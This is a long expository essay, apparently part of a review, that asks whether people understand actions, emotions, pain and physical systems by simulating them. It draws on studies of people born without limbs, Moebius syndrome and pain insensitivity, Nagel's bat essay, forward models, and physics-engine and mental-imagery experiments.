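| Hand actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median, seven people) | 10 | 14 |
| Leg actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median, seven people) | 18 | 17 |
| The same hand actions mimed in full view, out of 20 (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The eighth person, who was born without legs as well, did worse than the controls with both kinds of dots. We would expect this if simulation helps with dots, but one person's low score might also just mean that they are bad at the task.

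In an earlier study of five of these people, Vannuscorps and Caramazza had instead concluded that vision alone can cope with even very poor displays. Three of the five had done worse with hand dots than with leg dots, relative to the controls, but the other two had done slightly better, which the researchers took as proof. When they reanalysed the scores, they found that about 30% of ordinary people would have shown an even larger advantage for hand actions, so the two might have done better still if they had grown up with arms. The researchers recruited three more people to get a clearer result for the group, and the difference between hands and legs emerged.

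They now propose that simulation is a supplement for hard cases. When an action is familiar and easy to see, the observer matches it to memory quickly and effortlessly. When the match fails, covert imitation can keep the movement in mind for longer, much as silently repeating a phone number does. People born without upper limbs are indeed worse at remembering hand postures for even a few seconds. Covert imitation can also let the observer work out which of her own actions she is imitating. Similarly, some people who can no longer read after brain damage identify a letter by tracing its shape.

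This proposal fits the results, but there is fairly little evidence for it. The researchers describe it as an early hypothesis, and people rarely have to recognise an action such as fishing from 12 dots. Three of the eight participants had no arms at all, but one had working hands attached just below her shoulders, so she could presumably imitate some of the finger movements. The finding about ordinary mime doesn't depend on her, because all five participants in the first study, including a woman with no arms, did as well as the controls.

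Recognising that someone is playing the guitar is also a modest kind of understanding. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, notes that researchers have used "action understanding" to mean perceiving an action, identifying its goal or working out the actor's intentions. People without the relevant limbs seem able to do more than perceive the action. Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite earlier work in which they inferred a movement's likely outcome, or the actor's state of mind, from fine details of the movement as efficiently as controls did.

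Rizzolatti also writes of understanding an action "from the inside", which he thinks vision alone cannot provide. Pomper and colleagues note that testing this claim properly requires first deciding how to measure that kind of understanding. People without arms seem to have it if it means inferring goals and outcomes. But if it means knowing what it is like to perform the action, recognition tests cannot detect it.

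### Faces that cannot move

Direct matching has also been a popular explanation of how people read faces. On this view, an observer recognises anger by covertly copying a frown. Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that usually paralyses both sides of the face from birth, makes such copying largely impossible. Several studies have found that people with the syndrome score below average at recognising expressions, but it often affects vision as well, so the paralysis may not be the cause.

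In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) gave five difficult tasks to 11 people with Moebius syndrome and a control group of 25 highly educated young adults. In one task, participants had to identify an expression that appeared for only 150 milliseconds. In others, they judged a person's state of mind from the eyes alone, or distinguished genuine smiles from fake ones. The researchers set a demanding standard, counting someone as normal only if they scored no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the controls' average on every task.

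Two of the 11 met this standard. If recognising expressions efficiently requires covert imitation, all 11 should have failed, so these two are enough to refute the claim. Neither had unusually mild paralysis. One was among the most severely affected and could only move her upper eyelids and make slight movements of her cheeks and mouth. The researchers filmed both of them trying to make six expressions, and the control participants could not tell which was which.

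The other nine are harder to interpret. Seven of them did as badly or worse at recognising whose face they were looking at, or what emotion a voice expressed, and covertly copying an expression shouldn't help with either. Those with weaker general visual skills also tended to do worse on the first three expression tasks. This suggests that problems with vision or thinking explain much of the variation. The main exception was a participant who did significantly worse at spotting fake smiles than at all three comparison tasks. She was also the only one of the 11 who could not move any part of her face. Her result fits the simulationist view, but it is one of dozens of comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

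### Judging pain without having felt it

Pain is a different test, because people with congenital insensitivity to pain lack a sensation rather than a movement. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, asked such people to judge how much pain others feel. According to Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006), none of the 12 patients grimaced or pulled away from pinpricks, strong pressure or heat.

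The patients first rated events described in words, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or being bitten by a mosquito. Their ratings of other people's pain matched those of the controls. They also saw pain in people's faces about as readily as the controls did. But they differed from the controls on video clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back, that had no visible faces or audible cries. The patients gave these clips lower pain ratings, varied more among themselves, and found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

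A simulationist can explain this pattern in the same way as the results with dots. Everyone has heard that dental drilling hurts, and a grimace is easy to read, but a viewer who sees only a fall has to work out how much it hurt. An ordinary viewer may do so by partly feeling the pain, but may instead rely on memory. Someone who has fallen off a skateboard knows how much it hurts and can apply that knowledge to other people without feeling anything at the time. The patients lack both the memories and the mechanism, so the study cannot show which of the two explains the pattern.

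### Have they learned another route?

Simulationists can object that people who have lived without a process since birth may have learned to compensate. For example, someone born without arms might be exceptionally good at recognizing hand movements by sight, while most people rely on simulation. Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept that this is possible.

However, if some people have learned another way to recognise actions, as the objection suggests, then simulation is not necessary. At most, the objection leaves open the weaker claim that people with arms and mobile faces normally use simulation.

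There is some evidence against that weaker claim too. In the study of facial expressions, the two successful participants confused the same emotions with each other as the controls did, which would be surprising if they were using a very different method. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* (Vannuscorps, Pillon and Andres, 2012) reports that a man born without arms was slower to tell left hands from right when the drawings showed awkward positions. Psychologists had treated this pattern as a sign of motor imagery, or imagining one's own movements. Vannuscorps and Caramazza also describe a patient, J.R., who found it increasingly difficult to perform actions as a disease destroyed more and more of the brain areas that would support simulation. Over three years, he continued to recognise actions as quickly and accurately as other people. He had not had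 a lifetime to learn a new method, although a slow illness does allow some time to adapt.

Compensation seems more likely in the case of pain. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher, but the controls' ratings were not related to their empathy. In a later brain-imaging study by Danziger and other colleagues, patients with higher empathy scores also showed stronger activity in regions used for taking another person's perspective. According to the British Psychological Society's account of that study, the researchers suggested that the patients were compensating for their inability to simulate the sensory side of pain.

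A more serious limitation is that these studies test only one kind of simulation. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, point out that a person born without arms has spent her life watching other people use theirs. She cannot replay a hand movement in her motor system, but she might replay it visually. If the steps of the replay corresponded to the steps of the movement, she would be emulating it without reusing the mechanism that produces it. The results therefore refute the claim that recognising actions requires motor simulation, but not the claim that it requires some form of emulation. People might instead match a movement to a stored description, which would not count as emulation, but the experiments cannot distinguish this from visual replay.

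Ostarek and Bottini suggest studying things that people can experience through only one sense, so that no other sense could fill the gap. Colour is the obvious choice. People blind from birth judge the similarity of verbs such as "sparkle" and "glimmer" much as sighted people do, but they may do so by thinking of sounds or textures that are similarly strong or steady. In another study, they didn't seem to know the usual colours of animals. This could be because nobody had told them, since sighted people's conversation is a poor guide to those colours. A blind woman can learn that flamingos are pink by hearing it once, but it is much less obvious that anyone could tell her what pink looks like.

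### What is it like to be a bat?

In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, the scientist Marco Loggia responded to Danziger's imaging study by asking how humans can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. The philosopher Thomas Nagel considered a harder case in his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* He argued that an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, which does not work like any human sense.

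Nagel could imagine having webbing on his arms, catching insects in his mouth and spending the day hanging upside down in an attic. He argued that this would tell him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat, which was what he wanted to know. He had only his own mind to imagine with, and it was not equipped for the task. In the terms of the simulation debate, he could change the inputs to his own mind, but he lacked the bat's mechanism for processing them.

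Nagel was also unsure that more science would help. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as well as any human physicist, because lightning is not tied to how it looks to people. Physics makes progress by setting such appearances aside. With an experience, the appearance is what needs explaining, so a description that can be understood from any point of view seems to lead away from it. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how experience could be a physical process, but he did not conclude that it isn't one.

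Nagel thought that one person can know what another's experience is like if they are similar enough for one to take up the other's point of view. Nadia can therefore know what Tom's headache is like. But Nagel doubted that he could know what experience is like for a person deaf and blind from birth, or that such a person could know what Nagel's experience is like.

The philosopher Kathleen Akins replied in *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993) that Nagel had given up on science too early. She asked what neuroscientists' findings about bat sonar implied about the bat's point of view. The sonar works only over short distances, which makes the bat "myopic". It is also highly specialised. The moustached bat's call includes a steady tone of about 61 kilohertz, and much of its hearing is devoted to a narrow band around that pitch. As the bat flies towards a target, its movement raises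 the pitch of the echo, so the bat lowers the pitch of its call to keep the echo within the band. An insect's beating wings make the echo waver, which the bat's hearing is well suited to detect.

These facts make it unlikely that the bat's sonar provides anything like a dim version of what a person sees in a moonlit garden, with trees and houses in the distance. Akins even questioned whether sonar gives the bat a point of view on a world of objects, as human sight does. In another essay, *A Bat Without Qualities?*, she challenged the assumption that an experience divides neatly into the information it carries, which science can describe, and a pure feeling, which science must leave out. If the two cannot be separated, nobody has grounds to say in advance how much science will leave unexplained.

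Nagel had conceded that people might develop ways to describe the structure of an experience to those who cannot have it, though he expected these descriptions to leave something out. Akins makes it much harder to say how much they would leave out, or to be sure that they would leave out anything. But a reader who masters everything she says about echoes and wingbeats still cannot imagine perceiving a moth by sonar. That part of Nagel's argument survives, even if Akins is right that being unable to imagine an experience does not prove that science must miss some fact.

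The necessity claim therefore looks stronger for knowing what an experience is like than for predicting, explaining or changing a system, but even here it needs some loosening. David Hume thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue except one could picture the missing shade if he saw the others in order. The man has never had the experience, but his visual system can produce it. Nagel made a similar point in a footnote about blind people who detect nearby objects by making clicks and listening for the echoes. He thought that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. A person seems to need the ability to produce a state close enough to the original, and closeness is a matter of degree.

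The claim is plausible in that form, but perhaps only because of what "knowing what it is like" means. The philosopher David Lewis argued that this knowledge is a set of abilities to remember, imagine and recognise an experience, rather than information. If Lewis is right, the claim is close to true by definition, since imagining an experience already means producing something like it. The claim is much more substantial if Nagel is right that there are facts to be known here, but then it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

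Danziger's patients can say how much a drilled tooth hurts, and they can recognise pain in a face. They presumably know distress from other parts of their lives, and since pain is distressing, they may also know some of what it is like to be in pain. Most people would still say that the patients are missing something that a rating from 1 to 10 cannot show.

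## Do people understand physical things by running a model of them in the head?

People may use their own minds as models of other people's minds, but they have no such ready-made model of a pulley or a stack of plates. To emulate these objects, as Craik thought people do, they must use a model they have learned. The most detailed account of how a brain could learn and use such a model comes from research on how people control their own bodies, which are physical objects too.

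### Finding a light switch in the dark

Suppose Nadia reaches for a light switch in a dark room. Signals from her muscles and joints take time to reach her brain, so if she steered by them alone, she would be reacting to where her hand was a moment ago. When her brain sends a command to her arm, it also sends a copy to a forward model, which gets around the delay by predicting where the arm will go.

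Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, calls this model an emulator. He proposes that the brain combines its predictions with the evidence of the senses in roughly the way a Kalman filter does. Engineers use Kalman filters to keep track of a moving thing from imperfect measurements. The filter starts from its latest estimate of where the thing is and adds the expected effect of the command, which gives a prediction. It works out what the sensors should report if the prediction is right and compares this with what they do report. Then it corrects the prediction by some fraction of the difference, called the gain:

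new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The gain depends on how far the filter can trust each source. In the simplest case, it is the squared typical error of the prediction divided by the sum of the squared errors of the prediction and the measurement. Say that Nadia's hand was 20 cm along the wall and she commands a movement of 10 cm, so the model predicts 30 cm. Her joints report 34 cm. If the prediction is typically off by 1 cm and the joint signals by 2 cm, the gain is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the new estimate is

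30 + 0.2 × (34 − 30) = 30.8 cm

Her brain relies mostly on the prediction. Her fingers might instead brush a picture frame whose position she knows to within half a centimetre. If this also puts her hand at 34 cm, the gain rises to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the estimate to 33.2 cm. The next prediction starts from whichever estimate she has reached.

Grush compares this to a ship's crew navigating by chart. They plot where the ship should be, given its last position, speed and rudder angle, then take bearings on landmarks. They should trust the plot if the sea is calm and the bearings are poor, but trust the bearings if those are good and the currents are strong and unpredictable. Real navigators rarely weigh the two perfectly, and Grush doesn't claim that brains do either.

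His main evidence is an experiment in which Daniel Wolpert and his colleagues asked people to move a hand without seeing it and then say where it was. People thought their hands had gone further than they had. This error grew with the duration of the movement up to about one second, then shrank for longer movements. That pattern is hard to explain if people use only prediction or only sensation, but it makes sense if they combine the two. At first there is no feedback to correct the prediction, so a small bias builds up, and then signals from the arm arrive and reduce it.

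Grush calls a forward model an "emulator", but it doesn't have to emulate the arm in the sense of going through corresponding steps. He points out that it could be a huge table of past commands and their results, in which the brain looks up the closest entry. Such a table would match the arm only in its inputs and outputs. Alternatively, the model could have a part for each important property of the arm, such as one group of neurons for the elbow's angle and another for the arm's inertia, with connections that mirror how these properties affect each other. Grush assumes the brain's model is closer to this second kind, but he treats this as an open empirical question.

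### Imagining with the senses shut out

If the gain is zero, the senses no longer correct the model. If the brain also stops its commands from reaching the muscles, the model can run by itself. Nadia's imagined hand moves from 20 cm to 30 cm to 40 cm while her real hand stays in her lap. Grush thinks people imagine movements this way, and that visual imagery can work similarly.

A robot called Murphy, built by Bartlett Mel in the 1980s, shows how a system can plan a movement by running a model of it. Murphy had to reach objects without hitting obstacles, using an arm with three joints and a camera that projected the scene onto a grid of 64 by 64 units. At first it moved its arm by trial and error, while each unit in the grid learned to predict its next state from its neighbours and the current motor command. Murphy could then disconnect the camera and the arm and move only the picture of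 its arm, backing up whenever the picture showed a collision. Once it had found a clear path, it reconnected the arm and made the whole movement in one go.

No part of Murphy's model corresponds to its elbow. The same unit can show part of the hand at one moment and an obstacle at the next, so Murphy emulates the changing picture, not the arm that causes it. Grush describes a possible alternative that represents objects and limbs in space and uses them to work out what the camera would see. Both designs produce a moving picture, but only the second goes through steps that correspond to the arm's movements. Similarly, a person who pictures a machine at work may be running a model of the machine or only of how such machines look, and probably couldn't tell which by introspection.

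There is some evidence that human imagery resembles this. Martha Farah and her colleagues asked a woman to imagine walking towards objects, such as the side of a bus, until they filled her view. After surgeons removed the visual area on one side of her brain, the imagined objects filled her view from further away, as if the space for her mental images had shrunk. Mark Wexler and his colleagues asked people to rotate shapes in their minds while twisting a handle, and they did much better when the shape and the handle turned in the same direction.

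Grush contrasts his view with Marc Jeannerod's motor simulation theory, which is separate from the simulation theory of other minds. Jeannerod held that imagining a movement is only the motor system working with its output blocked. Grush compares this to a pilot moving her hands and feet with no aircraft attached, so that her movements produce no instrument readings or view from the cockpit. His own account adds a flight simulator that produces both in response to her movements. He argues that the brain needs something similar because a command to the muscles is not a sensation. For example, the command to rotate an imagined "b" is presumably the same as the command to rotate a "d", but the resulting images differ.

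Grush also uses his theory to explain a pattern among amputees who still feel a missing limb. Those who can't move the phantom limb were often paralysed in the real one before they lost it. During the paralysis, the forward model would have adjusted to predict that commands to the limb produce no movement. People who lost a working limb didn't go through this adjustment, and they can often still move the phantom. Both groups can plan movements, so the difference is hard to explain with a theory that equates imagery with planning.

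More recent researchers doubt that either man was right about how much imagining a movement has in common with making it. Hurst and Boe (2022), in *Imagining the way forward*, describe five theories of motor imagery, including one by Scott Glover and Marek Baran. Glover and Baran propose that people plan imagined and real movements in the same way, but then fill in the imagined ones using attention and memory, without producing detailed commands to the muscles. They found that counting backwards slowed imagined reaching much more than real reaching. Imagined and real movements take about the same time when they are simple and familiar, but their durations differ more when they are complicated or new. O'Shea and Moran (2017), in *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?*, concluded that psychologists still poorly understand the mechanisms behind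 motor imagery.

The largest recent comparison gives Glover and Baran less support than it first seems to. Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory*, combined results from 697 brain-imaging papers. Of the brain volume consistently active when people imagine movements, 60% is also active during working-memory tasks, which require holding and updating information for a short time, but only 28% is active when people actually move. However, the working-memory network was more than twice as large as the movement network, so it had more room to overlap. When the researchers made the networks equal in size, the difference was small, at 36% and 32%. The papers also predate 2020, and two tasks can use the same area for different purposes. The researchers also discuss recordings from inside the motor cortex, where activity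 during imagined wrist movements kept much of the structure it has during real ones but took a form that does not drive the muscles.

These results challenge reuse more than emulation. If Glover and Baran are right, a person who imagines reaching for a cup doesn't send muscle commands to a model of her arm, but she still goes through the movement from start to finish and monitors its progress. If people can simulate movements without using the machinery that produces them, it is easier to believe that they can simulate falling plates.

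### A physics engine in the head

Video games use software called a physics engine to work out how objects fall and collide. From the position, speed and mass of every object, it calculates where everything will be a fraction of a second later, then repeats the calculation. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have something similar in their heads. As Ullman et al. (2017) describe it, a person who looks at a tower of blocks reconstructs it internally, with some uncertainty about properties such as position and friction, and runs the reconstruction forward.

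Because she is uncertain, one run isn't enough. The model that Battaglia and colleagues tested copies the tower but shifts each block at random, typically by about a fifth of its shorter side. It adds a small random force, about as strong as a light tap, lets gravity act, and records how many blocks fall. Then it starts again with a new copy. If five runs of a ten-block tower dropped 0, 3, 8, 9 and 10 blocks, the average would be six, and the model would rate the tower as fairly likely to fall. When all the runs agree, the tower is a clear case. A range of outcomes may also help people judge near misses. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues point out in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* that people can tell when one ball almost knocks another into a goal.

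In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the noisy model's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation with an exact physics simulation, with no uncertainty, was only 0.64. People were correct only about 66% of the time. One tower would stand, but it was so delicately balanced that almost any small shift would bring it down. It was among the least stable in both people's ratings and the noisy model's.

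The researchers had chosen the amount of noise to fit these ratings, so a close match was partly to be expected. They then kept the same settings and asked ten other people which way similar towers would fall. The average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. In two more experiments, some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and people could tell which by their colour. In the last experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off. Some tables had barriers along their edges, and in some trials an arrow showed where the bump would come from. Each time, the researchers also tested a version of the model that ignored something relevant.

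| What people judged | Correlation with the full model | Correlation with a reduced model | What the reduced model ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a tower would fall | 0.92 | 0.64 | Uncertainty |
| Which way it would fall | 0.80 | 0.61 | Uncertainty |
| Whether it would fall, with heavy and light blocks | 0.80 | 0.63 | Weight |
| Which way it would fall, with heavy and light blocks | 0.78 | 0.41 | Weight |
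| Which colour would fall off a bumped table | 0.89 | 0.68 | Barriers |
| The same, with an arrow showing the bump's direction | 0.86 | 0.64 | Barriers |

People therefore seem to take account of weight and barriers in roughly the way a simulation would. The evidence about the arrow is weaker, because a model that ignored it did nearly as well (0.82), and the difference could be due to chance. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in each person's answers that people base a judgement on only about three to seven runs of the simulation. In every experiment, the simulation model predicted the ratings better than combinations of visible features, such as the height of the tower, which people could use without simulating anything.

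These experiments compare only the answers. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, object that many mechanisms could produce the same answers. A person might predict a ball's flight by following it moment by moment or by applying a formula for its path, just as Ben and Ana reach the same product by different methods. Earlier researchers had recorded how long people took and where they looked, which reveals more about the steps. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) argues that rules could be as flexible as simulation if they covered general physical behaviour and not only particular situations. The tower experiments rule out some simple rules, but they don't rule out a good set of general ones.

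### Does imagery only act out what people already believe?

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had objected to similar claims about mental imagery decades earlier. Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues had asked people to memorise a map of an island, picture it, and move their attention from one place to another. People took longer when the places were further apart, as if they were scanning a real picture. Pylyshyn replied in *The Imagery Debate* (1981) that people know it takes longer to look across a larger distance, and act out that knowledge when asked to imagine doing it. When people with the same kind of mental map only had to say in which direction one place lay from another, distance no longer affected their response time.

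He also asked readers to imagine sliding a yellow filter over a blue one and say what colour they see where the two overlap. The colour they see comes from what they know or guess about filters, because nothing in the head mixes light. Stich and Nichols later made much the same point about the imagined aeroplane.

Daniel Schwartz and John Black asked people whether a knob on the rim of one gear would meet a groove on the rim of an interlocking gear when the two turned. Davis and Marcus describe two ways to answer. People can picture the gears turning until the knob arrives, which should take longer the further the gears have to turn. Or they can compare the distances along the two rims, which should take about the same time whatever the angle. The response times largely fitted these expectations. A realistic drawing encouraged people to picture the turning, while one that looked like a geometry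 problem encouraged them to compare distances.

Pylyshyn could say that the people who took longer were acting out their knowledge that larger turns take more time. His objection is harder to apply to another of Schwartz's experiments. Two glasses of the same height, one narrow and one wide, are filled with water to the same level, and people are asked which must tilt further before it pours. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong. Those who imagined tilting them did much better.

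The correct answer is the narrow glass. Water pours when its surface reaches the rim, so if the water starts a distance d below the rim and the glass has radius r, the angle θ satisfies

tan θ = d / r

If the water in both glasses is 2 cm below the rim, a glass with a radius of 2 cm starts to pour when tilted 45 degrees, and one with a radius of 4 cm at about 27 degrees. Few people could have worked this out, and most who answered without imagery believed the opposite. So the people who pictured the glasses were not just acting out the answer they would otherwise have given.

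Pylyshyn could still reply that people who imagine the tilt are using tacit knowledge, which guides what they imagine although they cannot state it. Perhaps they are, but if they use that knowledge to work out how a slightly tilted glass changes as it tilts a little further, and repeat this step to get the answer, they are emulating the glass. Any learned model has to store information about the thing it models. Pylyshyn was right that vivid imagery and realistic timing don't prove that someone is emulating. But he gave no reason to think that people never do, and it is hard to see why imagining the tilt would change the answer if the imagined steps played no part in producing it.

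### Too weak and too strong

Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate, but they argue that simulation explains only a small part of how people reason about physical things, because people can answer questions that simulation handles badly or not at all. For example, everyone knows that an eel in a closed fish tank will stay in the tank. To work this out by simulation, a person would have to know how eels swim and then run through many ways the eel might move. It is much easier to use the rule that things stay inside closed containers. The same rule works for a box of odd-shaped objects that someone is shaking violently, which would be extremely difficult to simulate.

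A simulation also needs a fully specified starting point, at some level of detail, and people often don't have one. Someone on her way to buy a dining table knows she won't be able to carry it home on a bicycle, though she hasn't chosen the table yet. People can also reason about design, or work backwards from an effect to its cause, while a physics engine is most directly useful for predicting what happens next. And before people can simulate anything, they have to decide what to include. A weight on a string can swing, spin or get tangled, and the string may stretch or snap. A simple model of a pendulum ignores most of this, and people can't work out from the model alone when it is reasonable to do so.

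Their other objection, that simulation is too strong, applies the argument from error to physical things. Someone with an accurate physics engine and noisy perception should not make large, systematic mistakes, yet many people misjudge which side of a balance beam will go down. Experience doesn't always prevent such mistakes. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson, a regular scuba diver, once swam out to a boat to fetch weight belts for herself and two friends. She put on her own, took one in each hand, slipped into the water and sank. She had carried these belts for years and knew they were meant to make divers sink, but she didn't think of that until she was at the bottom of the harbour.

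Battaglia and colleagues reply that people do much better when a problem involves objects they can see moving or act on, and that most people were right even in many of the older experiments. A study of pendulums by Kevin Smith and his colleagues partly supports them. When people had to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cut the string, many of their drawings were badly wrong, but they were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight. They may have used a simulation to place the bucket and a mistaken theory to make the drawing.

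If so, researchers need to say in advance when people will simulate and when they will not. Davis and Marcus complain that without this, the physics-engine account makes no general predictions, because its defenders can explain any failure by saying that people used another method. There has been some progress. Smith and his colleagues also asked people to watch a ball bouncing around a table and say which of two targets it would reach first. Their answers generally fitted a noisy simulation. But on some tables the ball had to reach one target first, whatever path it took, and there people answered much sooner than a simulation could have, apparently because they saw that they didn't need to follow the ball. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (2019) raises the possibility that people also switch to rougher reasoning when a simulation becomes too demanding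 or they have too little experience of the material.

### Are two events ever likelier than one?

Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. In the best-known demonstration that people get this wrong, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and 85% of people rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020), in *Broken Physics*, looked for the same mistake in judgements about moving objects, where simulation should prevent it.

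The researchers showed 60 people short animations in which a pink sphere fell towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, before the two could collide. After each clip, people estimated either the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, or the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. Each person answered both questions about each of eight scenes, with other clips in between, and no one mentioned noticing the repeats until the researchers pointed them out.

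On average, people gave the sphere a 37.4% chance of ending up on the grass and a 44.7% chance of being hit and then ending up there. The second figure should be no higher than the first, but on average 72% of the participants made it higher. In a second experiment with 180 people, the researchers varied the wording to check whether people had misread the question as asking what would happen if the cannonball hit the sphere. They concluded that misreading did not explain the effect, and they found the same effect in different scenes in a third experiment with 100 people.

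Someone who counts the results of simulations shouldn't make this mistake. If the cannonball knocks the sphere onto the grass in four runs out of ten, the sphere lands on the grass in at least those four. Someone who ran a few new simulations for each question might occasionally get a higher number for the combined event by chance, but chance wouldn't lead most people to make the same error.

In *Partial Mental Simulation Explains Fallacies in Physical Reasoning* (2021), Ilona Bass and her colleagues suggest that people save effort by simulating only the objects that seem relevant. When a question about the sphere doesn't mention the cannonball, people sometimes leave it out of the simulation, and the imagined sphere then usually falls into the hole. When the question mentions the cannonball, they include it, and it often knocks the sphere aside.

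To see how this produces the error, imagine that a full simulation puts the sphere on the grass in 50 runs out of 100, and that in 45 of these the cannonball has hit it. Without the cannonball, the sphere reaches the grass in only 5 runs out of 100. If people leave the cannonball out 40% of the time when the question doesn't mention it, their average estimate for the sphere alone will be

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%

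This is less than the 45% they give for the combined event. Every run obeys the laws of probability, but people use different simulations to answer the two questions. Bass and colleagues tested their model on scenes like those of Ludwin-Peery et al., and it closely matched people's judgements, including the errors.

The explanation also fits experiments by Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman (2025), which suggest that people can keep very few objects moving in their imagination at once. But anyone who accepts it must concede a good deal to Davis and Marcus. People can't find out which objects matter by running the full simulation, since avoiding that is the point of leaving things out. They must rely on cues such as the wording of the question, or on general knowledge, as the engineer does when she decides to copy the plane's wings and not its seats. A rival explanation, which involves no simulation,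 is that a collision gives people a reason for the sphere to land on the grass, making the story more convincing. Researchers could compare the two explanations by drawing people's attention to the cannonball before asking only about the sphere. If Bass and colleagues are right, this should raise people's estimates and reduce the error.

### From turning gears to a rule

The same person may move between simulation and rules within a few minutes, which researchers can miss when they ask whether people simulate or use rules. Schwartz and Black observed this switch in another set of experiments, reported in *Shuttling Between Depictive Models and Abstract Rules* (1996). They described a row of gears, each touching the next, and asked which way the last would turn if someone turned the first clockwise.

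Suppose five gears sit in a row and the first turns clockwise. It pushes the second anticlockwise, the second pushes the third clockwise, and so on to the fifth, which turns clockwise. People began by working through the row this way, and many moved their hands as if they were turning the gears. After several problems, they noticed that the last gear turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd, and the opposite way if it is even. From then on they mostly stopped gesturing and answered more quickly, because they only had to decide whether the number was odd or even. With 131 gears, a person who imagined each one would have to pass the movement along 130 times, but the rule gives the answer immediately.

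Schwartz and Black suggest that instead of experimenting, people imagine what they would try with real gears and generalize from the results as they would from observation. Emulation is therefore important to understanding the gears, but only temporarily. Someone who has found the rule, or has only read it in a book, can predict the last gear's motion without simulating anything. The necessity claim is therefore false for prediction, even in a case where most people begin by emulating.

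People went back to imagining the gears when the rule failed. It fails, for example, when three gears are arranged in a triangle so that each touches the other two. If the first turns clockwise, the second has to turn anticlockwise. The third touches both, so it would have to turn in both directions at once, and none of the gears can move. The odd-even rule only works for rows, so someone who has only memorised it would say that the third gear turns clockwise. To see that the gears will jam, or to explain why neighbours in a row turn opposite ways, she has to think about what happens where two gears touch. She could picture the teeth pushing against each other, or she could use the fact that touching gears always turn in opposite directions and check each pair.

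## How much of a system can a person run in the head?

People can imagine the gears in a row one at a time, but a falling tower of ten blocks has many parts moving at once. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman report nine experiments, with 313 people in total, that tested how many objects people can imagine moving at once.

### One ball at a time

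Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* describes a task in which people watched an animated ball bounce around, as if on a racquetball court, until it vanished. They then imagined the rest of its movement and judged when it would have hit the ground. Their estimates were close to the truth. Other people saw two balls bounce in different rhythms before both disappeared, and they did much worse.

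Balaban and Ullman compared these answers with two models. Suppose one ball would land one second after vanishing and the other after two seconds. In a parallel model, a person imagines both balls moving at the same time, so she should report the landings after one second and two seconds. In the simplest kind of serial model, she follows the first ball to the ground before she starts moving the second, so she reports the second landing after three seconds instead of two. The serial model fitted people's answers better.

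Further experiments ruled out several other explanations. Having to give two responses didn't account for the difficulty, which remained when the balls passed behind something instead of vanishing and when the physics was extremely simple. Offering people money for accurate answers made little difference. Very strong cues that the two balls belonged together, such as moving in tandem, helped somewhat, but people still did far better when they could see both balls until they landed.

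Balaban and Ullman had expected a limit of three or four balls. People can follow about that many moving objects by sight, and *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* cites experiments in which people followed eight slow-moving objects with 94% accuracy. A researcher writing in Undark found that people could imagine about three or four still images before the measured effect disappeared. The imagined balls therefore seem to be so demanding because they move.

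Imagined scenes leave out more than people might expect. Harvard Gazette's *‘Imagination’* (2026) asks readers to imagine a person walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. Most people will picture some details, such as the colour of the ball or where the person stood, and not others. Yet even Ullman says that when he closes his eyes he can see a tower of blocks falling, and that it doesn't feel limited.

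These results make it unlikely that people move ten blocks at once in their heads, as a video game does, but they don't refute the physics-engine account, which Ullman still favours. A person might treat a toppling tower as one or two large objects, and she needs less precision to judge that it will fall than to say when a ball will land. The limit should matter most when objects affect each other. To predict whether two balls will collide, she has to know where both are at the same moment, so if she can move only one at a time, she has to remember where the first ball was at each moment.

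### Following the rope

Hegarty's *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* describes experiments in which people worked out which way a pulley in a system would turn when someone pulled the rope. They answered fastest about the upper pulley, which was nearest the pulled end, more slowly about the middle one, and slowest about the lower one. They looked at the pulley in question and the parts before it in the chain of causes, but not at the parts after it. These results suggest that they did not picture the whole system in motion. All the parts move together when the rope is pulled, so with such a picture they should have been able to answer equally quickly about any pulley, just by looking at that part of it.

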